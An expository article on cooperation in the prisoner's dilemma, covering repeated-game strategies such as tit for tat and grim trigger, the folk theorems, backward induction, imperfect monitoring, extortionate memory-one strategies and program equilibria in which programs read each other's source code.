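# Cooperation in repeated and one-shot games: strategies that react to past play and programs that read each other's code

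## The prisoner's dilemma and the two kinds of conditional strategy

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Game theorists have long treated it as the basic model of cooperation that self-interest undermines. Two firms deciding whether to keep their prices high face a similar problem, as do two rival states deciding whether to spend less on arms.

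Players can escape the dilemma without an outside authority if they can make their moves depend on something about each other. Players who meet repeatedly can respond to what the other did in earlier rounds. If players act through computer programs, each program can read the other's code before picking a move, which can sustain cooperation even in a single encounter.

### The payoffs and the case for defecting

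The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two suspects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with a version in which a prosecutor holds Tanya and Cinque in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, they get token sentences on a firearms charge. Staying silent counts as cooperation and confessing as defection. The same structure fits an ordinary trade. Bill has a blue cap and would rather have a red one, Rose has a red cap and would rather have a blue one, and each would most like to have both. Whatever the other does, each is better off keeping their own cap, but both prefer a swap to no swap.

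When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. Each player gets R, the reward, if both cooperate, and P, the punishment, if both defect. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. A common choice is T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which gives the following table, with the row player's payoff first.

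| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row does better by defecting in both cases, so Row doesn't need to guess what Column will do. One move strictly dominates another when it earns more against every move the opponent could make. The table is symmetric, so defection strictly dominates cooperation for both players. If both follow this reasoning, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, each player needs to know only his or her own payoffs to reason this way.

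A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by switching alone. Mutual defection is the only cell that qualifies, because a player who switches from it alone drops from 1 to 0. From mutual cooperation, either player can go from 3 to 5 by defecting, and where only one player cooperates, that player can go from 0 to 1 by defecting. Randomising adds no further equilibrium, since any chance of playing a dominated move lowers a player's expected payoff.

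### Minimax and feasible payoffs

A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the other players can force on that player when the player responds as well as possible. Let Column cooperate with probability q. Row's best response is to defect, which earns 5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q on average. Column minimizes this by choosing q = 0, so Row's minimax payoff is 1, and by symmetry Column's is too. In this game the minimax payoff equals the Nash equilibrium payoff, though in other games it can be lower. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* reserves "individually rational" for payoffs above the Nash equilibrium payoff, whereas Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, applies it to payoffs at or above minimax. Because the two payoffs are equal here, both definitions set the threshold at 1.

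Feasible payoffs are the pairs that the players can reach on average by some choice of strategies, including random ones. If Row cooperates with probability p and Column with probability q, Row's expected payoff is

3pq + 0·p(1 − q) + 5(1 − p)q + 1(1 − p)(1 − q).

When Row always cooperates and Column cooperates half the time, for example, Row averages 1.5 and Column 4. On a graph with Row's average payoff on one axis and Column's on the other, the possible pairs of averages fill a four-sided figure with corners at (1, 1), (0, 5), (3, 3) and (5, 0). Mutual cooperation, at (3, 3), is on the outer edge. Two players who took turns exploiting each other would average (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 each, less than the 3 they get by cooperating every time. Not every prisoner's dilemma has this property, and some writers add to the definition the condition that R be at least (T + S)/2.

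Removing every point that gives either player less than 1 leaves a region with corners at (1, 1), (1, 4⅓), (3, 3) and (4⅓, 1). The folk theorems show that, under varying conditions, the points in this region can occur in equilibrium when players meet repeatedly or submit programs that read each other's code.

### Playing again: moves that depend on the record

A strategy for a single game can be just one move, such as "defect", but a strategy for a repeated game has to cover every history of play that might arise. Each round of the prisoner's dilemma can end in four ways, so there is one possible history before the first round (the empty one), four before the second and sixteen before the third. *Repeated Games* defines a strategy as a mapping from all possible histories to a probability distribution over moves, and treats any rule that omits a history as invalid. A strategy without randomness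 must specify five moves for a two-round game, which allows 32 possible strategies, and 21 moves for a three-round game, which allows more than two million.

Most rules that people study are far simpler than this count suggests. A rule s assigns a move s(h) to each record h. Tit for tat sets s(h) = C when h is empty and otherwise copies the opponent's last move. Grim trigger sets s(h) = C until the opponent defects and s(h) = D forever after. Both are history-conditioned strategies, which are rules that choose a move based on the record of past moves.

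To compare such rules, one needs a way to add up payoffs over many rounds. The usual method weights each round by a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, so that a player who earns u₀ in the opening round, u₁ in the next and so on has a total of

U = u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …

δ can measure patience, in which case a point in the next round is worth δ points now, just as money due next year is worth less than money today. It can also be the probability that there is a next round. The players then reach the round with payoff u₃ only if the game continues three times in a row, which has probability δ³, so the expected total is the same sum. Both meanings can apply at once. A player who values a point in the next round at 0.95 of a point now, in a game that continues with probability 0.9, has an effective δ of 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855.

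If δ is the probability that the game continues after each round, the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), or ten when δ = 0.9. Multiplying a player's expected total payoff by 1 − δ gives an average per round, which can be compared with the payoffs of the single game. When δ = 0.9, two players who always cooperate each have an expected total of 30, or an average of 3 per round.

Repeating the game doesn't change the payoffs in each round, but defection is no longer dominant. At δ = 0.9, a player who always defects against grim trigger gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 14, while steady cooperation would bring 30. Against an opponent who always defects, steady cooperation brings 0 and steady defection brings 10. The best opening move is therefore to cooperate against grim trigger and defect against the opponent who always defects, so no strategy is best against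 both. This assumes that the game has no known final round. Players can't punish a defection in a known final round, which changes the analysis of the whole game.

### Submitting a program

In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other programs' source code and outputs a move. Tennenholtz traces the underlying idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who described in the 1940s how a computer program is both a set of instructions for a machine to carry out and a file that the same program or another one can read and compare. CliqueBot uses programs in both ways. It carries out instructions to compare its own file with the other program's, and it cooperates only if the two texts are identical.

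Events in a two-player program game run in a fixed order:

1. Each player chooses a program and submits it, without having seen the other's. Neither can change it afterwards.
2. Each program receives the text of the other as input.
3. A computer runs both programs, and each one outputs a move.
4. The two moves take effect together, once, and the table determines the payoffs.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) write run(π₁‖π₂) for the move that program π₁ outputs when it receives program π₂. The outcome is the pair run(π₁‖π₂), run(π₂‖π₁), and each player gets the payoff that the original game assigns to that pair. Choosing a program is thus a move in a larger one-shot game, whose Nash equilibria are called program equilibria. Players can still simply cooperate or defect by choosing a constant program, which ignores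 its input and always makes the same move.

The dominance argument compared Row's two moves while holding Column's move fixed. In the program game, Column's program reads Row's, so changing Row's program can change Column's move. "Always defect" therefore need not be the better program against a given program, even though defection is still the better move against any given move.

Seeing the opponent's move would not have the same effect. The philosopher David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days and who could help each other with the harvest. The farmer who receives help today gains nothing by returning it tomorrow. His neighbour foresees this and offers none, so both lose their harvests. With the payoffs above, a second mover who has seen the first mover cooperate gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Unlike the farmer who would act second, the owner of a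 submitted program has given up the chance to reconsider.

The definition needs some care because two programs can have rules that no pair of moves satisfies. If one program copies its opponent's move, the other does the opposite, and each runs the other to find its move, neither ever halts. Tennenholtz avoids the problem with a programming language that has no loops. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) limits running time. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) either requires programs to halt or counts a failure to halt as a default move, such as defection.

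A program also needs its own text to compare itself with another. That text can be a further input, but it need not be, because programmers know how to write programs that reproduce their own source code. Howard published one in BASIC that recognises itself. It has 37 lines: 18 of instructions, 18 that store those instructions as data, and one that marks the end.

### Two responses to a defector

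In the repeated game against an opponent that always defects, tit for tat cooperates in the first round because its record is empty, earning 0 while the defector earns 5. After that defection, tit for tat defects in every later round, and both players earn 1 per round. At δ = 0.9, the later rounds are worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 to each player, so tit for tat totals 9 and the defector 14. Their discounted averages per round are 0.9 and 1.4.

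In the program game, the defector submits a one-line program that outputs D. CliqueBot compares that program with its own source code and defects because they differ. Both players earn 1 in the game's only round.

| | Tit for tat | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|
| What it must observe | The opponent's last move | The opponent's program |
| When | After each round | Before the only move |
| Moves against a defector | C, then D in every later round | D |
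| Its payoff and the defector's | 0 and 5, then 1 and 1 per round | 1 and 1 |

Tit for tat cooperates in the first round to learn how its opponent plays, which loses it one point against a defector, the difference between P and S. It can use what it learns only if it plays the same opponent again and has an accurate record of the earlier move. In a one-round game, it plays exactly as an unconditional cooperator would. CliqueBot reads its opponent's program before moving, so it doesn't give up that point or need a second round, but it is protected only if the opponent runs the program it shows. A player who could show a copy of CliqueBot and run a program that defects would score 5 against it.

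Howard drew a related contrast with the tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod had run around 1980, in which programs played the repeated game. Axelrod's entrants could recognise individuals, because they knew which opponent they were facing and could recall its earlier moves. Howard imagined a tournament in which the players wear masks but can inspect each other's programs, so they recognise types rather than individuals. A program can recognise a type without predicting its move. CliqueBot doesn't predict what the defector will do, and it would defect just as readily against a program that always cooperates.

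### Origins

In January 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma one hundred times in a row. The payoffs were in pennies and differed between the two players. According to Roth's *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (1993), mutual cooperation paid the row player ½ and the column player 1 in each round, and mutual defection paid them 0 and ½. If only one player defected, the defector earned 1 as the row player or 2 as the column player, and the other player lost 1.

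Over a hundred rounds, equilibrium play would have earned Row nothing and Column 50 cents, while full cooperation would have earned Row 50 cents and Column a dollar. In the experiment, Row earned 40 cents and Column 65 cents. Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against the view that people tend to play Nash equilibria, and in favour of a principle of splitting the difference. *Some Experimental Games* (Flood, 1958) proposed this principle as an addition to the theory.

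John Nash disagreed with Flood and Dresher's interpretation, and they printed his comments with their results. He objected that they had tested one long game, not a hundred short ones. A strategy for the long game is a full plan of play, including how to respond to the other player's earlier moves. Nash then described the pair of strategies now known as grim trigger. He wrote that with exactly one hundred rounds the pair is only very near equilibrium, but that it is an equilibrium if the stopping point is uncertain or if the game is endless and payoffs carry interest. These two conditions correspond to the two interpretations of the discount factor. To study the single game, he proposed rotating the opponents and telling nobody what the others had chosen until the end. Flood and Dresher kept to their own interpretation, and a single pair of players could hardly have settled the matter. Nash's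 theoretical point did not depend on the data, and in 1959 Robert Aumann proved a more general result on cooperation in endlessly repeated games.

Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the name "prisoner's dilemma" first appeared in print in a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, though writers often credit Tucker with it.

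Work on programs that read each other began a generation later. The economist Preston McAfee described such programs in an unpublished paper of 1984. Howard reached the same result independently and learned of McAfee's work only as his own article was going to press. He credited the idea to Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players whose programs were written on their foreheads as numbers. Ariel Rubinstein treated the subject in a 1998 book on bounded rationality, and Tennenholtz's paper followed in 2004. As *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes, all four works contain the same program, which cooperates with a copy of itself and defects against every other program. Duclaux and colleagues credit Tennenholtz with introducing the setting, which overlooks the earlier work. Tennenholtz's own contributions were the term "program equilibrium" and a theorem that extends beyond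 the prisoner's dilemma to games with any finite number of players.

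## Theorems on repeated play: cooperation sustained by past moves

As Nash observed, two grim-trigger players can be in equilibrium when their game has no known end. The minimum weight they must give to later rounds depends on the payoffs, and we can find it by comparing a player's total weighted payoff from continued cooperation with the total from defecting.

### How much the future has to count

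Suppose that Column plays grim trigger. If Row always cooperates, Row gets R in every round, a discounted total of R/(1 − δ). If Row defects, Column defects in every later round, and Row can then do no better than defect too. Counting from the round of the defection, Row gets T once and P ever after. The timing makes no difference, because the rest of the game looks the same from every round as long as both have cooperated. Row therefore has no reason to defect when

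R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. If δ is the chance of another round, grim trigger can sustain cooperation in a game with an expected length of only two rounds. If δ measures patience, a value of 1/2 means a discount rate of 100 percent per round. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, finds the same threshold for slightly different payoffs and concludes that only extremely impatient players would be tempted to defect.

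No strategy can sustain cooperation in every round at a lower δ than grim trigger, because grim trigger already holds a defector to the minimax payoff for ever. Less patient players can still take turns exploiting each other, with permanent defection as the penalty for breaking the pattern. The player whose turn it is to be exploited expects 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on, and would get 1 in every round by refusing. Going along is worthwhile if 5δ/(1 − δ²) ≥ 1/(1 − δ), which holds when δ ≥ 1/4. Whether taking turns works at a lower δ than constant cooperation depends on the payoffs. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives an example of a prisoner's dilemma in which permanent defection is the only equilibrium below δ = 1/2.

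Tit for tat punishes less harshly than grim trigger, so it can require more patience. Its next move depends only on the opponent's last one, which leaves Row three patterns to compare: always cooperate, always defect, or alternate between defecting and cooperating. Always defecting earns the same as it does against grim trigger, so the old condition still applies. Alternating earns T, S, T, S and so on, since Column punishes each defection one round later, just as Row returns to cooperation. Row has no reason to alternate when

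R/(1 − δ) ≥ (T + δS)/(1 − δ²), or equivalently δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

Here the threshold is 2/3. At δ = 0.6, for example, Row gets 7.5 against tit for tat by always cooperating, 6.5 by always defecting and about 7.8 by alternating, so Row would alternate. Against grim trigger at the same δ, Row would cooperate. Tit for tat is in equilibrium with itself only if δ meets both conditions. The alternation condition is stricter whenever T + S exceeds R + P, as it does here (5 against 4).

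### Whether the players would carry out the punishment

A Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that a player would not want to carry out. Subgame perfection rules this out by requiring the strategies to form an equilibrium after every history, including those the strategies would never produce.

Grim trigger passes this test at δ ≥ 1/2 if the rule counts a player's own defections as well as the opponent's. Both players then defect forever after any defection, and neither gains by cooperating alone. If the rule counts only the opponent's defections, a player who has just defected must cooperate in the next round against an opponent who is certain to defect, and would do better to defect too.

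With these payoffs, tit for tat is not subgame perfect at any δ. Suppose that Row has just defected and that both players will follow tit for tat from now on. Column defects while Row cooperates, then they swap each round, so Column gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. If Column instead ignores the defection and cooperates, both players cooperate from then on and Column gets 3 in every round. Punishing is at least as good for Column only if 5/(1 − δ²) ≥ 3/(1 − δ), which means δ ≤ 2/3. But players refrain from defecting first only if δ ≥ 2/3. Both conditions hold only at δ = 2/3, and even then tit for tat is not optimal after a round in which both defected. Following it means mutual defection forever, worth 3 in total, while a player who cooperates once starts an alternation of 0, 5, 0, 5 worth 6. Rasmusen similarly concludes that tit for tat is "almost never perfect" in games without discounting.

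### The folk theorem

The folk theorem extends the reasoning behind grim trigger to other outcomes and other games. In its Nash form, it guarantees that for any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than minimax, the infinitely repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with those average payoffs whenever δ is close enough to 1. It is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it before anyone could say who had proved it.

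The proof is short. Choose moves that produce the target payoffs, using a lottery that all the players can see if a mixture of outcomes is necessary. Everyone makes these moves until one player deviates, and the others then hold that player to minimax for ever. If v is the player's target payoff, û the most that the player can get in the round of the deviation and m the player's minimax payoff, deviating doesn't pay when

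(1 − δ)û + δm ≤ v, or equivalently δ ≥ (û − v)/(û − m).

Because v is greater than m, the right-hand side is below 1, so a high enough δ always exists. With û = 5, v = 3 and m = 1, the threshold is again 1/2. Without a shared lottery, players can approximate a mixture by rotating through the outcomes in fixed proportions.

This version leaves open whether the others would really punish for ever, since holding someone to minimax can lower the punishers' own payoffs. James Friedman avoided the problem in 1971 by using a milder penalty. After any deviation, the players switch permanently to a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, where no player gains by changing strategy alone. The resulting equilibrium is subgame perfect, but it can support only payoffs above those of the one-round equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma this restriction excludes no payoffs above minimax, because the equilibrium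 payoff and the minimax payoff are both 1, but in other games it can exclude some. Fudenberg and Maskin mention two firms that compete by choosing quantities, where Friedman's theorem does not show that one firm can keep earning the profit it would make by committing to its quantity first.

Fudenberg and Maskin closed the gap for two players, and one of their examples shows why this was difficult. Each player chooses C or D. Both get 1 if both choose C, and both get −1 if both choose D. If only one player chooses D, that player gets −2 and the other gets 0. C is dominant, so the one-round game has an equilibrium that gives each player 1, the highest payoff in the game. But the minimax payoff is 0, so a full folk theorem has to include equilibria in which both players average much less than 1. To hold a deviator to 0, the other player must choose D and get −2 in each round, which hurts the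 punisher more than the deviator. In earlier work by Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and separately by Ariel Rubinstein, players who fail to punish are themselves punished for longer, and players who fail to carry out that punishment are punished for longer still. This works if players don't discount future payoffs, but it fails with discounting, because rounds far in the future count for little and the punishments can't keep getting worse.

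In Fudenberg and Maskin's solution, both players minimax each other for a fixed number of rounds after any deviation, then return to the original path. If either deviates during the punishment, it starts again. The punishment must be long enough to cancel the gain from deviating, but mild enough that completing it is worth more than receiving the minimax payoff forever. Suppose that in the example the players aim for 0.5 each, with a lottery that picks mutual C three times in four and mutual D otherwise. When the lottery picks mutual D, a player gains 1 by choosing C instead. One round of mutual D as punishment replaces an expected 0.5 with −1, a loss of 1.5 in the next round, so it deters the deviation if 1.5δ ≥ 1. Receiving −1 and then 0.5 per round is worth more than 0 if 0.5δ/(1 − δ) > 1. Both conditions hold above δ = 2/3.

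In the prisoner's dilemma, the same construction produces a gentler rule than grim trigger. After any defection, both players defect for two rounds and then cooperate again. A defector gains 2 at once and loses 2 in each of the next two rounds, so the rule sustains cooperation if δ + δ² ≥ 1, which holds when δ is at least about 0.62. One round of punishment is never enough, because a loss of 2 in the next round is worth less than a gain of 2 now.

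With three or more players, mutual minimaxing may be impossible, and the folk theorem can fail. In Fudenberg and Maskin's counterexample, three players each have two options, and all three get 1 if they choose the same option and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other. Yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives them an average below 1/4, because whatever the players are supposed to do in a round, one of them can always secure an expected payoff of at least 1/4 by deviating. All three always get the same payoff, so nobody can reward the punishers without also rewarding the person they punished. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that the folk theorem holds for any number of players if the payoffs can vary independently enough to allow such rewards.

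### Choosing among the equilibria

The folk theorem allows cooperation in equilibrium, but it also allows nearly any other outcome. Mutual defection in every round is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma at every δ, and so are many unfair arrangements when δ is high. In one such arrangement, Column cooperates in every round, Row cooperates in odd rounds and defects in even ones, and any departure sets off permanent defection. At δ = 0.9, Column's payoffs of 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on have a discounted total of 15.8, more than the 14 from defecting at the start. Even in a round when Row defects, Column gets 14.2 from continuing to cooperate and 10 from defecting. Column therefore accepts an average of 1.58 per round while Row gets 3.95.

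In Rasmusen's version of the theorem, any sequence of moves over any finite number of rounds can be the outcome of some subgame-perfect equilibrium, provided the players are patient enough and the condition on payoffs for three or more players holds. He concludes that claiming a particular behaviour arises in such an equilibrium is meaningless, since almost any behaviour does. For example, the theory is consistent with both a cartel that keeps prices high and one that collapses in its first week.

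The proofs also assume that the players already agree on a target and a punishment, and don't show how two people who have never spoken would arrive at the same plan. Grim trigger and "always defect" are each in equilibrium when both players use them, but not when one player uses grim trigger and the other always defects, in which case the grim player loses a point in the opening round. Players might settle on (3, 3) for reasons of fairness and efficiency, since it is the only outcome on the outer edge of the feasible set that treats them equally. But the definition of equilibrium doesn't include those criteria, and they give less guidance when the payoffs differ between the players, as they did in Flood and Dresher's game. Evolutionary models instead track which rules spread in a population.

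### A known last round

The argument for cooperation fails when the players know how many rounds the game will last. In the last round, neither player can be punished later for defecting, so both defect. Their moves in the second-to-last round therefore can't affect the last one, so both defect in that round too. The same reasoning carries back to the first round. This argument, called backward induction, applies to a thousand rounds as well as to ten, even though grim trigger can sustain cooperation in an open-ended game that lasts two rounds on average.

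When the prisoner's dilemma is repeated a known number of times, defection in every round is the only Nash equilibrium outcome, not merely the only subgame-perfect one. Rasmusen shows this by eliminating strategies in stages. No equilibrium can involve cooperation in the last round, because a player could defect there without being punished later. Since both players are sure to defect in the last round, the same argument applies to the round before it, and so on back to the first. An equilibrium strategy can still call for cooperation under some condition, provided that the opponent never meets it. For example, Column might defect unless Row has cooperated ten times, while Row never cooperates.

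Uncertainty about when the game will end helps sustain cooperation only if there is no known limit on the number of rounds. If the players know that the game will stop at some unknown point before round 100, the maximum number of remaining rounds shrinks as they play, and backward induction still applies. If each round has the same chance of being followed by another, the game ahead looks the same no matter how many rounds the players have completed.

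A known final round does less harm to cooperation in games with more than one Nash equilibrium, because the players can use a good equilibrium as a reward and a bad one as a punishment. In a two-round example from *Repeated Games*, the row player accepts a payoff of 3 in the first round when 5 was available, because doing so leads to a second-round equilibrium worth 5 rather than one worth 1. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so players can't reward or punish each other this way.

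Backward induction also requires that each player be certain of the other's reasoning. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, asked what happens if Column thinks there is a small probability q that Row can play only tit for tat. In their argument an ordinary, self-interested Row has good reason to imitate tit for tat:

1. If Row defects right after Column has cooperated, Column learns that Row is ordinary. Backward induction then applies, and both defect until the end.
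2. Column can cooperate until Row defects and then defect for good. With n rounds left, this earns full cooperation throughout if Row is the tit-for-tat type, and costs at most one sucker's payoff if not. Column's expected gain over mutual defection therefore grows with n.
3. By playing tit for tat, an ordinary Row earns nearly as much as Column does.
4. Row's gain from defecting first is a single temptation payoff, so with enough rounds left Row prefers to keep up the imitation.

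Kreps and colleagues rescale the payoffs so that mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1. If a is the temptation payoff and b the sucker's payoff on that scale, Row is certain to play tit for tat while more than (2a − 4b + 2q)/q rounds remain. Payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 become a = 2 and b = −½. If q is 1 percent, the formula gives 602 rounds, so in a game of 10,000 rounds Row plays tit for tat for at least the first 9,398. The number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on q but not on the length of the game. These limits are loose. In one of their examples, the formulas rule out defection only while more than ten rounds remain, although the players should defect only in the last round.

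Cooperation can arise even if Column knows that Row is ordinary, as long as Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row will then play tit for tat in the hope of deceiving Column, and Column will pretend to be deceived because both profit. This works because Row's type isn't common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds also makes cooperation possible.

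Other kinds of doubt have weaker effects. Kreps and colleagues found that if each player thinks the other might enjoy returning cooperation more than exploiting it, there is an equilibrium with cooperation until near the end, but permanent defection can also remain an equilibrium. If only one player's preferences are in doubt, both defect throughout. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that by choosing the type of irrationality a player might have, however small its probability, a theorist can support approximately any two-player payoffs above minimax in a long enough game. Doubt about the opponent can therefore sustain cooperation in a game with a known end, but it also brings back the whole range of equilibria.

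Limits on memory can also make cooperation possible in a finitely repeated game. In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), Abraham Neyman kept the players fully rational and informed but restricted the complexity of their strategies. His *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1995) spells out the measure, which is the number of states in the smallest machine that can carry out the strategy. Grim trigger needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

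In a game of 100 rounds against a grim-trigger opponent, the most profitable plan is to cooperate 99 times and then defect, for a total of 302. The opponent makes the same move in every round, so a machine needs 100 states to keep count and follow this plan. With 99 states, the best it can do is defect in round 99, which earns 98 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 300, the same as steady cooperation. If neither player's machine can have more than 99 states, two grim triggers are therefore in equilibrium even though the players know when the game ends. Neyman's later theorem covers machines large enough to count the rounds. As the game gets longer, the equilibrium payoffs still approach the full set of feasible payoffs at or above minimax, provided that the size limit on at least one player's machine grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds.

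### Mistakes and unclear observation

So far, every player has made the move they intended, and the opponent has seen it. Suppose instead that two players are cooperating and Row defects once by accident. What happens next depends on the rule they both use. Each cell of the table lists Row's move first.

| Rule | Error | 1 round later | 2 rounds later | 3 rounds later | 4 rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
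| Tit for tat | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D | D, C |
| Grim trigger | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| Two rounds of punishment | D, C | D, D | D, D | C, C | C, C |

The two tit-for-tat players go on punishing each other for the previous punishment, and their average falls from 3 to 2.5 per round. Only another error can end the alternation, and that error may lead to mutual defection as easily as to cooperation. If each player errs with the same small probability, the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four outcomes in the long run, however rare the errors are. Both players then average (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25, the same as if they had chosen their moves by tossing coins. After an error, two grim-trigger players never return to cooperation, while players who punish for two rounds lose a few points and then resume cooperating.

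Cooperation is harder to sustain when players cannot observe each other's moves directly. Under public monitoring, all players see the same imperfect signal, such as a market price that falls both when a cartel member secretly sells too much and when demand is weak. They must sometimes punish after a bad signal even if everyone cooperated, because otherwise nothing would deter cheating. Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, proved that the folk theorem still holds if the signal can distinguish deviations by different players. Their central condition is that, at some combinations of moves, no deviation by one player produces the same probabilities of public outcomes as a deviation by another.

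Suppose two partners see only whether their joint project succeeds. If the chance of success drops from 90 to 50 percent whichever of them shirks, a failure gives no clue about who was responsible, so the condition isn't met. Any punishment must then fall on both, and because the project sometimes fails even when both work, both lose some of the gains from cooperation. If the two kinds of shirking affect what the partners observe in different ways, they can shift future payoffs from the likelier culprit to the other. This punishes one partner without wasting what the two could have earned together.

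Under private monitoring, each player sees a separate signal and doesn't know what the other saw. This undermines the usual strategies, which depend on a shared record. If Row sees what looks like a defection and starts to punish, Column may take the punishment for the first offence. Row has to guess what Column believes, and Column has to guess what Row believes about that. Even so, Sugaya (2022) proved in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* that the folk theorem holds for almost all two-player games with private monitoring if each player can receive sufficiently many different signals. The result doesn't require the players to communicate or to see a shared lottery.

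These theorems fix the quality of the signals and let δ approach 1, but in practice the two can change together. Firms that adjust prices every hour instead of every month discount very little between decisions, but an hour of sales data also reveals much less about whether a rival has cheated. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, derived a limit on how strong the players' incentives can be, given δ, the precision of the signals and how much payoffs vary in equilibrium. Patience alone can't support cooperation if the signals become uninformative quickly enough as δ approaches 1.

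### Strategies that remember one round

Many simple rules depend only on the previous round. Such a rule consists of an opening move and four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round. With the outcomes ordered CC, CD, DC and DD, and the player's own move listed first, tit for tat is (1, 0, 1, 0), grim trigger is (1, 0, 0, 0) and "always defect" is (0, 0, 0, 0). Probabilities between 0 and 1 describe players who, for instance, forgive a defection one time in three.

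Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found that some of these rules let one player fix a relation between the two players' long-run average scores, whatever the opponent does. They proved it with determinants, but there is a more direct route. Let Row's probabilities be p₁ to p₄, and let v₁ to v₄ be the long-run shares of rounds that end in CC, CD, DC and DD. Row cooperates in a share v₁ + v₂ of all rounds. Because each outcome sets the chance that Row cooperates next, that share must also equal p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄. Subtracting one from the other gives

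(p₁ − 1)v₁ + (p₂ − 1)v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄ = 0,

and this holds for every strategy that Column could use. Row can choose the four coefficients to match a combination of the two players' payoffs, and the equation then forces that combination to average zero.

Suppose Row wants his gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 to be three times Column's. For each outcome, Row subtracts three times Column's gain from his own. Dividing the results by 26 makes them small enough to produce valid probabilities.

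| Last round (Row, Column) | Row's payoff − 1 | Column's payoff − 1 | Row's − 3 × Column's | Divided by 26 | Row's chance of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 2 | 2 | −4 | −2/13 | 11/13 |
| C, D | −1 | 4 | −13 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| D, C | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| D, D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the two rows where Row cooperated, the last column equals 1 plus the coefficient. Press and Dyson give the same strategy, (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), and call the factor of 3 the extortion factor.

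If Column always cooperates, only CC and DC can occur. Row leaves CC with probability 2/13 and returns to it from DC with probability 7/26, so the long-run shares are 7/11 and 4/11. Row averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 ≈ 3.73 and Column averages (7 × 3)/11 ≈ 1.91. Row's gain over 1 is therefore 2.73, three times Column's gain of 0.91. If Column tosses a coin in every round, the averages are 2.56 and 1.52, and the ratio of gains is the same. If Column always defects, both end up with 1.

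Column's best response is therefore to cooperate in every round, which gives Row more than the 3 that mutual cooperation would bring. A longer memory wouldn't help Column, because Press and Dyson proved that, against an opponent who remembers one round, any strategy with a longer memory has the same average results as some strategy that also remembers only one. As the extortion factor rises, Row's best score approaches 4⅓ and Column's approaches 1, where Column has no reason to cooperate. This pair of limiting scores is one corner of the region that the folk theorem covers.

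Row can also set Column's average score to any level from 1 to 3. With the probabilities (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3), for example, Column averages exactly 2 however Column plays. Row cannot set his own score this way. Tit for tat belongs to the same family as the extortionate rules, with a factor of 1, so it enforces equal scores. When it meets the extortionate strategy above, the scores must be equal and also satisfy the three-to-one relation, so each player gets 1.

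Extortion works only if Row is committed to it. Once Column cooperates unconditionally, Row could average 5 by always defecting, so the two strategies are not in equilibrium. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. If Column expects Row to respond, Column can defect for a while, lowering both scores, until Row offers a better split. If Row will not change strategy, defecting only lowers Column's own score.

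## Theorems on programs that compare each other's text

Two copies of CliqueBot can cooperate in equilibrium even when the game is played only once. Tennenholtz extended the idea into a folk theorem for one-shot games with any finite number of players.

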